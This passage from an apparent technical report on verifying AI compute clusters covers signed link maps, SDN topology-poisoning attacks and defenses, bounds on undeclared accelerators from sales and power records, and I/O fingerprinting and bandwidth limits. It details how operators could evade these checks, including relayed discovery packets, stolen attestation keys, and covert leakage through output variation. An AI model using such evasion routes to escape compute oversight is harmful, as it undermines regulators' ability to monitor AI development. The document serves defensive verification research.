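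Comparing the lists is easy. The cables have 110,592 ends, so at 24 bytes per entry the lists would total about 2.7 MB, not counting signatures.

Requiring the reports from both ends of a link to match makes cheating harder, because the operator would have to alter two devices to invent or hide a link. To leave out a switch, the operator would also have to alter that switch's neighbors. However, this protection depends on network cards that can report their neighbors. If only the switches could do so, the verifier would have two reports for each of the 36,864 cables between switches, but only one for each of the 18,432 cables to network cards.

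The method also can't detect a group of switches with no cable to any declared device. If cluster membership depends on links, the group is a separate cluster, but it may still matter for a rule about the total number of accelerators.

### When the map changes during operation

Some networks include optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fiber to another without reading the data. Google uses them in its TPUv4 supercomputer. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how software configures the links between the supercomputer's 4,096 chips and uses the optical switches to route around faults. Software can therefore change even an accelerator's fastest links without anyone moving a cable.

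An optical circuit switch is a poor witness. *Experimental Evaluation of an SDN Controller for Open Optical-circuit-switched Networks* (Anazawa, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can't run a discovery protocol, so someone has to tell the control software what is plugged into each port. Most optical circuit switches in data centers also can't detect whether a signal is present. Versions with a power monitor can, but they weaken the light too much for many data center links. Operators therefore have to detect failures through the devices at either end.

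The same devices can also provide the evidence about links. Light passes straight through the optical switch, so two ordinary switches on either side receive each other's announcements as if a single fiber connected them. Their signed lists would show which ordinary switches are currently connected, but not the optical switch between them.

How long such a list stays correct depends on the equipment. The control software that Anazawa and colleagues tested could set up a new path in less than a second. Optical switches with tiny moving mirrors switch in milliseconds, but *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* puts the whole change at seconds, because transceivers and network cards have to restart. With these switches, the operator could reasonably agree to make no changes during a round.

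A pause is less practical for faster designs. *Occamy* (2026) describes switches that change their connections within microseconds or nanoseconds, so each port can serve many destinations in turn. The verifier would learn very little about such a network from a list of neighbors at one instant. Occamy's network follows a schedule of connections and adjusts it only occasionally to suit demand, so the verifier could ask for signed copies of the schedule and every adjustment.

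Wei and colleagues address a similar problem in locating faults. Their system receives the current state of the network and a timetable of upcoming changes, because a test that overlaps a change may produce a mixture of old and new results. In simulations, allowing for this mixture improved the system's F1 score for locating faults (1 is perfect) from 0.871 to 0.953, compared with an earlier method. But the system takes its timetable from the operator's control software. In an inspection, the operator should have to commit to the timetable before receiving the nonce, so it can't invent a change afterwards to explain a contradiction.

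Wei and colleagues also found that routing changes, without any change to the links, altered the paths of 15 to 28 percent of their tests. Such changes wouldn't affect a link map, but they could affect a bandwidth challenge between racks.

For many rules, the verifier could avoid the timing problem by checking which connections are possible. The fibers that lead to an optical switch stay in place even when the connections inside it change. If two groups of accelerators have fibers to the same optical switch, the operator could join them within seconds, so it would make sense to count them as one cluster. To prove that two clusters were separate, an operator would have to show that they shared no optical switch.

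The verifier would then need to know which device is behind each optical port. It could work this out by having the operator connect the ports in several combinations and comparing the neighbor lists after each change. This would be more reliable than the control software's database, which contains whatever the operator entered.

### Clusters with equipment from several vendors

Comparable lists are harder to collect from a mixed cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data centers differ in layout and suppliers, and that each supplier may have its own management tools. They doubt that existing tools could enforce rules across every combination. UFM can display third-party switches, according to NVIDIA's *Network Map*, but it doesn't attest what it discovers.

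Optical switches have no common control interface either. Anazawa and colleagues built a translator that let one program control switches from four vendors, whether they worked by robotic arms, moving mirrors or piezoelectric parts. Adding another vendor required only a new converter. A verifier could use a similar translator to read port tables, but it would have to run where the operator couldn't alter its output. Having each device sign a table in a standard format would be safer.

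Standards for checking a device's software are further along. OpenConfig's attestz project specifies how to attest switches that contain TPMs. According to the description on Ecosyste.ms, the switch owner runs the attestation service and the certificate authority. This suits a company that wants to detect tampering with its own switches, but an outside verifier would need to run the service itself or receive the original signed evidence.

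The lists also use different identifiers for devices. InfiniBand uses GUIDs, LLDP usually uses hardware addresses or device names, and attestation uses keys and certificates. To match entries across the lists, the verifier needs a signed statement that connects all of each device's identifiers. O'Gara and colleagues list secure identification of different kinds of devices as an open research question.

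Another difficulty is that the largest cloud companies manage their networks with custom hardware and protocols. Petrie and Aarne think replacing these with a governance system would probably be possible but costly.

### When one company makes everything

Buying all the equipment from NVIDIA would avoid most of these compatibility problems, but the verifier would then depend on NVIDIA for the link map as well as the accelerators.

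If NVIDIA makes the devices at both ends of a cable, matching reports are good evidence that the operator hasn't altered just one of them. They are much weaker evidence against a fault in firmware that both devices share, a stolen signing key, or false reporting that NVIDIA built in deliberately. A foreign government might worry that American authorities could make NVIDIA hide links in American clusters or report false ones in other countries. An operator would want assurance that its network map wouldn't reach a supplier that sells to its competitors.

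A second certificate could reduce this dependence slightly. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* explains that customers can add their own certificate chains to the card, and the owner of an InfiniBand switch can import its own certificate for the TPM's attestation key. A treaty inspectorate could use these features to certify devices it had examined. It could then recognize a device without relying on NVIDIA's certificate, but it would still rely on NVIDIA's firmware to describe the links correctly.

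Using switches from another company would help more. Suppose the example cluster used Ethernet, with network cards and aggregation switches from NVIDIA but edge and core switches from a different manufacturer. Each of the 55,296 scale-out cables would then connect devices from two manufacturers, so a false link would require cooperation or faults at both companies. The operator would have to buy 864 of its 1,440 switches from the second company, and both companies would have to support the same signed format.

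This wouldn't help inside a rack, where NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the NVLink switches. Independent network taps could check the manufacturers' evidence on the scale-out network, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes tapping NVLink as very difficult.

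## Protecting the map of links against forged entries

A link map built from switches' reports is only as accurate as the method that identifies each switch's neighbors. Since 2015, researchers have repeatedly broken and repaired one such method in software-defined networks, where a central program called the controller sets the forwarding rules that switches follow. The controller uses a map of the links to choose routes, so an attacker who adds a false link can divert or block other people's traffic. InfiniBand's subnet manager has a similar role.

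### How a controller discovers links

Alharbi, Portmann and Pakzad (2018), in *The (In)Security of Topology Discovery in OpenFlow-Based Software Defined Network*, describe the method that all major controllers use:

1. For each port of each switch, the controller writes a discovery packet that contains the switch's identifier and the port number.
2. It sends the packet to that switch, with an instruction to send it out through that port.
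3. The switch at the other end forwards the packet to the controller, and adds its own identifier and the port where the packet arrived.
4. The controller reads the starting point from the packet and the end point from the second switch's message. It records a one-way link between them.

A typical controller sends a discovery packet through each switch port in use every five seconds. The example cluster's switches have 92,160 ports in use, so its controller would send 18,432 discovery packets per second.

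The basic method doesn't check who wrote a packet, and switches forward discovery packets that arrive from servers. A compromised server can therefore send a packet that names a distant switch, and the controller will record a link from that switch to the server's own. Alharbi and colleagues tested the effect on a small tree-shaped network with 56 paths between hosts. One false link broke 4, 11 or 29 percent of the paths, depending on its position.

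### Authenticated packets and TopoGuard

Hong and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2015 and proposed a defense called TopoGuard. *An In-depth Look Into SDN Topology Discovery Mechanisms* (Marin, Bucciol and Conti, 2019) describes two ways TopoGuard protects the map. The controller signs the switch identifier and port number in each discovery packet, so a server can't make up a valid one. The controller also labels each port as leading to a server or a switch, based on the first traffic that arrives there, and raises an alarm if a discovery packet comes from a server's port. When a device disconnects, the controller clears that port's label, because the next device may be a different kind.

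Alharbi and colleagues added a message authentication code (MAC) to each discovery packet, with a new random key every time. This rejected every forged packet in their tests and raised the controller's processor time by 8 percent, averaged over 20 five-minute runs on a small emulated network.

The new keys prevent an attacker from storing a genuine packet and using it later, but two compromised servers can still relay a packet immediately, while its key is valid. *sOFTDP* (2017), which proposes a different discovery protocol, notes that authentication doesn't stop such a relay, whether the key is fixed or changing. A valid signature shows that the controller wrote the packet and that nobody altered it, but not which path the packet took.

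### Comparing the map with the traffic

*SPHINX* (Dhawan, Poddar and colleagues, 2015) uses traffic as a second source of evidence. It sits between the controller and the switches and reads their messages. It requires each active port to have only one neighbor and each link to work in both directions. These rules catch a single compromised server or switch, but two working together can create a false link that satisfies both rules.

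To catch accomplices, SPHINX compares the number of bytes that each switch on a route reports for the same traffic stream. It smooths each switch's figures over the last four reports and raises an alarm if the smoothed figure differs from the route's average by more than a factor of 1.045. If the average is 100 MB per report, a smoothed figure of 90 MB raises the alarm, but 97 MB doesn't.

Dhawan and colleagues tested SPHINX on 14 switches and ten servers, and in emulated networks with up to 10,000 hosts. It detected all their attacks and flagged false links within about 80 microseconds of receiving the offending packet. It raised no false alarms on three recordings of real traffic, but raised six in five minutes during a deliberately difficult test with eight competing streams. SPHINX used at most about 6 percent of the processor's capacity and 14.5 percent of the memory.

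The byte counts are useful only on links that carry traffic. The method also assumes an honest controller and an honest majority of switches. Dhawan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect a switch that removes and adds equal amounts of data.

### Measuring the delay

Skowyra, Xu and colleagues (2018) got past both defenses in *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*. They ran TopoGuard's public code and wrote their own version of SPHINX's published checks because they couldn't obtain its code. Two servers they controlled caused the controller to clear the labels on the servers' ports, then relayed discovery packets over a separate wireless connection. TopoGuard raised no alarm because the packets were genuine and the ports were no longer labeled as belonging to servers. SPHINX raises alarms about changes to existing links, not about new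 ones, and its byte counts matched because the two servers forwarded all the traffic.

Skowyra and colleagues also showed that an attacker could take over a server's network address while the server was moving to another port. They recommended tying addresses to cryptographic identities. Accelerators that sign with their own keys already have such an identity, so an attacker couldn't impersonate one just by copying its address.

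Their improved version, TopoGuard+, raises an alarm if a port disconnects or reconnects while a discovery packet is passing through it. It also estimates the delay on each link:

link delay = T − T₁ − T₂

Here T is the time the discovery packet takes to return to the controller, and T₁ and T₂ are the delays between the controller and the two switches. TopoGuard+ flags a link if its delay exceeds Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of recent measurements. If the middle half of the measurements fell between 5 and 7 milliseconds, the limit would be 13 milliseconds.

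The test network was again emulated, with a delay of 5 milliseconds on genuine links and 10 on the relay's separate connection. TopoGuard+ detected all the false links and every attempt to clear a label. In one case, it measured 22 milliseconds on a false link, above the limit of 14. The extra checks took 0.13 milliseconds when the controller wrote a packet and 0.30 when it processed one. Genuine links occasionally took 12 milliseconds, so some false alarms are likely, but the controller drops a link only after repeated failures.

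These delays are very long by data center standards. In 10 milliseconds a signal can travel about 2,000 kilometers through fiber, while a 100-meter detour inside a building adds only half a microsecond. Skowyra and colleagues also excluded attackers with specialized forwarding hardware, but the operator of a GPU cluster already owns such hardware.

Marin and colleagues later found six weaknesses in four defenses, including TopoGuard and TopoGuard+. They also devised two new attacks on Floodlight, a widely used controller, and concluded that fully preventing these attacks would require major changes to the controller.

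### When the forwarding rules are false

TopoGuard, SPHINX and TopoGuard+ all trust the software that controls the network. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024) presents Marionette, an attack that comes from within that software. It uses a malicious application or secondary controller that has permission to install forwarding rules.

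Suppose switch C lies between switches A and B. If a rule on C passes A's discovery packets straight on to B, the main controller records a direct link from A to B and misses the real one from A to C. Authentication can't detect this, because the packets are genuine and unaltered.

Marionette worked against five controllers and nine discovery protocols. On a fat-tree network with 36 nodes, it produced a map that was 92 percent similar to the real one but sent over 60 percent more traffic streams past an eavesdropper. Each switch kept its original number of links on the map, so counting links wouldn't have revealed the change.

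The same trick could affect signed neighbor lists from switches. If the operator left C off the membership list and set C to pass announcements through, A and B could list each other as neighbors, and both signatures would be valid. The verifier would need signed evidence of each switch's forwarding rules, because a switch with approved firmware can still have false rules.

Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, responded to Marionette with ChameleonDisc, a protocol that makes discovery packets hard to recognize. The controller sends three kinds of packet:

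- Ordinary discovery packets act as decoys.
- Packets with random contents follow the same links. The controller keeps a private record of the port that each one came from.
- If the map appears to change, the controller also sends packets that look like the messages of a newly connected server.

A rule that diverts only recognizable discovery packets makes the results disagree, and the controller then rejects the false link. An attacker could try to catch the random packets by guessing their type. With 100 false rules and 65,260 possible types, each guess succeeds with probability P = 100 / 65,260, or about 0.0015. The controller requires three consistent results in a row, so the expected number of rounds before the attacker succeeds is:

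1/P³ + 1/P² + 1/P ≈ 278 million

At one round every five seconds, that takes about 44 years.

In an emulated network with 50 switches and 252 links, ChameleonDisc detected all 100 relays, in a median time of 4.06 seconds. The controller's average processor use rose from 33.6 to 46.6 percent of one core. On a larger network with 120 switches and 816 links, sending packets every 15 seconds instead of every three cut processor use from 105 to 78 percent of a core but raised the median detection time from 4.3 to 11.8 seconds. The example cluster has 36,864 links between switches, more than 45 times as many as the larger test network, so the test gives little indication of the load at that size.

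The next table shows which defenses stop which attacks, according to Chen and colleagues. SPV, a defense from 2018, checks links with test packets that resemble ordinary traffic.

| Defense | Server forges a packet | Server resends an old packet | Switch relays a packet | False forwarding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication, fixed key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Authentication, changing key | Yes | Yes | No | No |
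| Delay measurements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SPHINX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SPV | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChameleonDisc | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Delay measurements fail against a malicious switch because it forwards packets at full hardware speed.

### When the operator owns the controller

All these defenses protect a network's owner from someone else. But in an inspection, the operator owns the controller and could edit the finished map. Some of the defenses are still useful if the verifier takes over the controller's role or gets signed evidence directly from the devices.

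| Defense | Use in an inspection |
|---|---|
| Authenticated packets | Useful if the devices or the verifier hold the keys, but not if only the controller does |
| Port labels | Manufacturers' certificates can identify switches and network cards more reliably |
| One neighbor per port, links in both directions | The verifier can apply both rules to signed lists |
| Byte counts | Useful if the devices sign them, but the operator may control every switch |
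| Delay limits | They can rule out a relay through a distant site, but not one in the same building |
| Random and disguised packets | Useful only if the verifier creates them and keeps the record of their origins |

ChameleonDisc would lose the most protection if the cluster's operator were the attacker. It trusts the main controller completely, and it assumes that attackers won't interfere with ordinary traffic because the disruption would expose them. But an operator can interrupt its own network, and no customer will complain if the cluster is running only the operator's own jobs.

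Byte counts could help reveal an undeclared accelerator connected to a port that an altered switch leaves off its signed list. The verifier could compare how much data the switch's listed neighbors sent to it with how much they received from it. But an accelerator that exchanges model updates often sends about as much as it receives, so the totals might still balance. Separate counts for each sender and recipient would reveal more, though an operator might object that they expose how it trains its models.

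The verifier cannot detect a relay from the packets' contents alone. Timing and bandwidth challenges can exclude distant or slow relays, but not a fast switch nearby. To rule that out, an inspector may have to follow the cable between the two ports and confirm that it passes through no undeclared device.

### Added and suppressed links

The attacks described so far mostly add links, but an operator may gain more by leaving one out. *Software-Defined Networks Topology Discovery Security and Drawbacks* (Ali, Muhammed and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, treats link removal as a separate class of attack that includes false reports of failure.

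Suppressing a link is easy, because a controller removes it from the map when discovery packets stop arriving. When Chen and colleagues dropped half the packets in both directions, 97 of 100 working links disappeared from ChameleonDisc's map within 45 seconds. They consider it correct to treat such a lossy link as unavailable, which makes sense for choosing routes. But a regulator would want the link to stay on the map, since the cable is still there and might work perfectly an hour later.

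Which error matters depends on what the operator has to prove:

| Claim | Effect of an added link | Effect of a suppressed link |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster is below a size limit | The cluster may look too large | Can hide a violation |
| Two clusters are separate | They look connected | Can hide a violation |
| All the chips bought for a site are networked there | Can hide missing chips | Some chips look missing |
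| A customer has the fast links it pays for | Can hide a shortfall | The service looks worse than it is |

An operator has no reason to make its cluster look larger than a limit allows, but an outside attacker might do it to get the operator into trouble. A verifier who checks only for the operator's likely lies could then falsely accuse the operator.

One wrong entry can greatly change the count when a rule counts all directly or indirectly connected accelerators together. If the example cluster consisted of two separate halves, one false link would make two clusters of 9,216 accelerators look like one of 18,432. If a single cable really joined the halves, omitting it from the map would make the one cluster look like two. That cable could carry 1.6 Tbit/s, 64 times the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s limit.

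Hiding the connections in a full fat-tree would take much more work. To make the example cluster look like two halves, the operator would have to hide roughly 9,200 of the 18,432 cables between the aggregation and core layers. A false map is therefore a bigger concern where a few cables join two otherwise separate clusters, and inspectors should focus on the places where such cables could run.

When the evidence about a link conflicts, the verifier can choose the reading less favorable to the operator's claim. Under a size limit, the verifier would count a link that only one end reports. If the operator has to prove that its chips are together, the verifier would ignore that link until both ends agree. In a fat-tree, ignoring a few faulty cables between switches wouldn't disconnect any accelerators, because data can take other routes. But each network card in the example cluster has only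 one cable to its edge switch, so a fault there would make an honest operator's accelerator look disconnected.

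## Counting accelerators when some may be faked or undeclared

A membership list can be wrong in the same two ways as a link map: it can contain entries that don't belong there, and it can leave entries out. Suppose S different keys, all with valid certificates, sign the verifier's nonce. The number of accelerators in the cluster is then:

T = S − F + U

The verifier knows S, the number of keys that answered, but not F, the number of those keys whose accelerators aren't in the cluster, or U, the number of undeclared accelerators in the cluster. If it can show that F is no more than f, the cluster has at least S − f accelerators. If it can show that U is no more than u, the cluster has at most S + u.

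The verifier can keep challenging a falsely declared accelerator until it fails. It can't challenge an accelerator that was never declared, and even a large number of valid reports from other chips puts no upper limit on U, the number of undeclared accelerators.

The errors can also cancel out. If the example cluster's list included a rack that had been removed from the building and omitted another that was in use, the total of 18,432 would be correct, but the omitted rack's 72 accelerators would be running without attestation.

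### Keys that answer without their accelerators

An operator might inflate the list to hide that it has sold or moved chips. If someone extracts an accelerator's private key, an ordinary computer can sign in its place while the accelerator works elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. It says existing chips probably could not resist the most capable states, and estimates that better-protected ones would take at least two years to develop.

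A computer with a stolen key can sign attestation reports, but it can't do an accelerator's work. If the verifier runs a bandwidth challenge between every pair in a rack, the fake accelerator fails all 71 of its tests. The verifier could also fill each accelerator's memory with random data, which would total 5.3 petabytes for the example cluster, and then ask for random pieces of it. The operator might store the data somewhere else, so the answers need a tight deadline and a clock that the verifier controls. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for agreements between rival states, includes memory challenges as an optional extra.

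Borrowed chips are harder to expose because they are real accelerators that join the cluster only for the test. A timed challenge rules out chips that answer from far away. To catch chips brought in by truck, the verifier can hold rounds without warning and compare the chips' keys with other operators' lists. Repeating the rounds helps because a cheating operator has to avoid exposure in every round. If each surprise round had a 10 percent chance of exposing the borrowed chips, 30 independent rounds would have a 96 percent chance of exposing them.

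Inspectors can check for both problems by choosing accelerators from the list at random and finding them in the building. A serial number on the outside doesn't prove that the right key is inside, so the inspector could have the operator unplug the tray and confirm that its four keys stop answering. The sampling formula for links applies here too. The draft gives the share of false entries that a clean sample rules out with 95 percent confidence:

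| Checks with no fault | Largest share of false entries | In the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 182 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 55 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18 |

These checks improve only the lower bound, because a sample from the list can't contain an accelerator that isn't on it.

### Accelerators that work without answering

An operator can easily leave an accelerator off the list, but somebody still has to buy it, house it, power it and supply it with data. Each of these activities can leave evidence.

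An undeclared accelerator might send its data over links that the verifier doesn't watch. O'Gara and colleagues describe a detour in which accelerators pass data to the server's CPU, which forwards it to other chips. They expect this to slow training, and suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to deter it further. In a Vera Rubin server, the link between GPU and CPU is still half as fast as NVLink, so most of the slowdown would come from the CPU's connection out of the server. The verifier should therefore include CPUs in the attestation round, ask for signed lists of their ports as well, and have inspectors look for extra cards in the trays.

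A few compromised devices could also join two clusters that the operator has declared separate. If each half of the example cluster trained its own copy of a model with 405 billion parameters, a single network card could send an 810 GB update to the other half in about four seconds. Encrypted links help, but a compromised device that holds its own cluster's keys could still pass data to the other cluster. The devices nearest the boundary need the most frequent attestation and inspection. A cautious verifier calculating an upper bound would count two clusters in one building as one until the operator has shown that they are separate.

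### Accounting for every port

The declared design uses all 92,160 ports on the example cluster's scale-out switches, with 18,432 leading to network cards and 73,728 to other switches. An undeclared accelerator would have to replace a declared one or connect through an extra switch, which the adjacent switches would list as an unknown neighbor.

Real networks also have spare ports and connections to storage and the outside world. If the verifier couldn't explain 1 percent of the ports, or about 920, there could be far more than 920 undeclared accelerators, because a port can lead to another switch. A single 1.6 Tbit/s port could serve eight accelerators at 200 Gbit/s each, or a whole hall of accelerators that exchanged updates only occasionally. The number of unexplained ports limits the bandwidth to hidden accelerators but not how many there are, so the verifier needs an explanation for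 every port.

### Accounting for power

A power meter also registers accelerators that sign nothing. The simplest upper bound is:

U ≤ unexplained power / power per accelerator

If the verifier can't explain 1 percent of the example cluster's 94 megawatts, that power could be running about 184 hidden accelerators, or two and a half racks. Power measurements can't detect accelerators that are switched off.

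An error of 1 percent may be optimistic, because the operator controls how much energy the declared work uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and its voltage. An operator can do the declared work efficiently, let the verifier assume that it was inefficient, and spend the difference on hidden work:

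hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE) / r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could plausibly need. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by cooling, idle chips and other overhead, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation needs. If a declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1 picojoule, a hidden one takes 0.5, and there is no uncertainty about overhead, the operator could hide 40 percent as many operations as it declared (0.2 / 0.5).

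Hidden work on the declared chips is also limited by their free time, and the lower of the two limits applies. An A100 runs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a chip that spends half its time on declared 16-bit work could use the other half to do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy ranges on A100s. The last column below applies their results to the example cluster, assuming Rubin GPUs behave the same way.

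| Situation | Hidden work, as a share of declared peak capacity | Equivalent accelerators at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.16 | 21,400 |
| A schedule designed to match the expected energy | At least 0.41 | At least 7,600 |
| Strictest conditions for the operator | 0.059 | 1,090 |

The strictest conditions include letting the verifier re-run the declared work at the voltage and clock speed it observed. All the figures also assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

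The conversion is only rough because the study is about hidden work on declared chips. Undeclared accelerators bring their own capacity and don't have to wait for free time, but each one adds idle power that a declared chip would draw anyway. Even so, the best case for the verifier is 1,090 accelerators, six times what a simple 1 percent error suggests. Without the extra conditions, power readings are too weak to support a count.

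The meter also has to cover the site's whole power supply. A generator or a second cable could power a hidden hall without affecting the reading, so inspectors need to trace the site's electrical connections as well as its network.

### Inspections and sales records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data center is immediately recognizable from the inside. Inspectors could count 256 racks quickly, but they might miss unlisted accelerators in ordinary-looking trays or in rooms they weren't shown.

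Inspectors have to choose which trays to check from those they find on the floor, not from the membership list. If 300 random trays contain only listed accelerators, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the 4,608 trays contain unlisted ones. That is 46 trays, or 184 accelerators if each tray holds four. To look for hidden rooms, inspectors can compare the floor space with the building plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests cameras and controls at the perimeter, in case operators move chips between visits, and says nuclear treaties provide a precedent for this much monitoring.

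A hidden building elsewhere is easier to find if it is large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the building. At the example cluster's power per GPU, 10 megawatts would run about 2,000 Rubin GPUs, so a site with 27 racks could stay below the detection limit.

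Sales records can be used to count chips without finding the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million chips with no known owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million chips would be enough for 54 clusters the size of the example.

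Records for one operator can be much more precise. If they show that the example cluster's operator has bought 18,700 accelerators and sold none, it has to account for the 268 that aren't on the list, perhaps as spares or chips written off as broken. The records would still miss any accelerators it bought secondhand or through another company.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Tracking works best for new chips, since millions were already in use before anyone began tracking them centrally. A register therefore has to start with owners' declarations and whatever sales records survive.

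### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

A verifier who can't rule out undeclared accelerators could try to make them less useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway for all data connections between a data center and the outside world. Guards and inspections have to ensure that there is no other way out. The gateway would work like this:

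1. It overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as certain port numbers. Some of the replacements have to be random. The operator and the verifier each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the gateway uses a combination of both, so neither side can choose the result.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since their timing could also carry a message.
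3. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the fiber gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is getting out.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and compares the results.

The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. If the operator can explain all the traffic and the declared work accounts for the cluster's capacity, the declared chips should have little capacity left for undeclared work. Undeclared chips could still compute, but they would have trouble sending out their results.

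The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. A re-run may not reproduce every word because of small rounding differences, so the checker has to tolerate some variation. An operator could use that variation to send out hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 Mbit/s in the worst case, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. An operator who faked hardware failures could send only about a kilobit per day. Making the computation exactly reproducible would close most of the larger leak, and the paper cites recent systems that nearly achieve this.

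At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster could leak 3.7 Mbit/s, and the one-terabyte model would take 25 days to send. That delay would matter little to someone who had spent months training the model in secret. The leak could also support training with another site. An update for a model with 405 billion parameters, compressed 150-fold, would take a little over three hours to send. Incoming updates could travel faster, because the design doesn't limit hidden messages in that direction.

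The storage looks affordable. For 100,000 GPUs, the operator would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million in hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 Gbit/s. Other researchers, however, have built devices that rewrite packet headers at that speed.

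### Closing the group by design

If the hardware prevented outside accelerators from joining a cluster, the verifier wouldn't have to find them all. Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed this approach, called the fixed set, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The chips in a set have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to anything else. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip should stop working if it detects changed firmware or an additional chip.

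If every rack in the example cluster were a fixed set, no group with fast links could have more than 72 accelerators, however many racks the operator had hidden. This would limit how many chips could work closely together, but not how many the operator could have. It would also prevent ordinary large-scale training.

An adjustable cap is more flexible, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might send false instructions to raise it. The chips would therefore have to check the regulator's signature on each instruction and reject old ones.

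Limits on outside bandwidth could be added to existing clusters. They rely on the fact that copies of a model exchange huge updates during training but don't need to communicate when they answer users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works out an example for a pod of 128 H100s and a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Traffic in one direction | Rate per pod |
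|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 100 times fewer exchanges, each compressed 100 times | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit (1 Mbit/s) | 0.125 MB/s |
| Answering users in text | 0.085 MB/s |

The bandwidth limit would slow training about a hundredfold, even with methods that need little communication. But loading the model into the pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need occasional exceptions. Inspectors would have to make sure the operator used them only for loading.

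In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a MIRI researcher, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a 1 MB/s limit on traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while answering text questions took about 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 KB/s. Training with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

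That result is encouraging but doesn't cover the best available methods, because the test didn't compress the updates. An update for the test's 8-billion-parameter model would be about 16 GB. If the operator compressed it by a factor of 146, as was done for Covenant-72B, it would be 110 MB and could pass through a 1 MB/s link in under two minutes. The second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would still allow 18 such exchanges per hour.

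Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other weaknesses in their monitor. It was software on the operator's own machines, which they call trivial to fool. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and didn't cover every network connection. Reinforcement learning might stay below the limit because it consists mostly of generating text. They mention that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits each tray's bandwidth with separate network processors, which could be harder to tamper with.

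Bandwidth limits also work better for small groups of chips than for large ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 MB/s to answer users. All 256 racks in the building together would need about 370 MB/s. The size of a training update depends on the model, not on the number of chips, so a larger allowance makes the exchange faster. The compressed update for a model with 405 billion parameters would take about an hour through one rack's allowance, but only 15 seconds through the whole building's. An operator who wants to prove that it isn't training large models could therefore limit each rack. If the operator is allowed to train across the whole building, the limit would have to apply to the building's external connections, where it would do little to keep other sites from joining the training run.

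### A bound for the example cluster

Suppose that all 18,432 listed keys respond and that inspectors match 3,000 of them to accelerators in the building without finding a fault. Suppose also that the operator has agreed to the strictest power accounting and that the sales records show 18,700 accelerators.

| Evidence | Bound | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and 3,000 checks | At least 18,414 | A random sample, with 95 percent confidence |
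| Sales records | At most 18,700 | No purchases outside the records |
| Power | At most about 19,520 | No other electricity supply, and no hidden chips switched off or running slowly |

A cautious verifier would estimate that the cluster has between 18,414 and about 19,520 accelerators, a range of 6 percent. If the sales records are complete, the range shrinks to 1.6 percent. The power figure is the least certain, because it extrapolates from measurements of A100s and assumes every hidden accelerator runs at peak speed. Twice as many hidden accelerators could do the same work at half speed, although their idle power would make them easier to detect.

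Adding a clean sample of 300 trays would show that the halls the inspectors have seen probably contain no more than 184 undeclared accelerators. If the power readings suggest more than that, the inspectors should look for another room.

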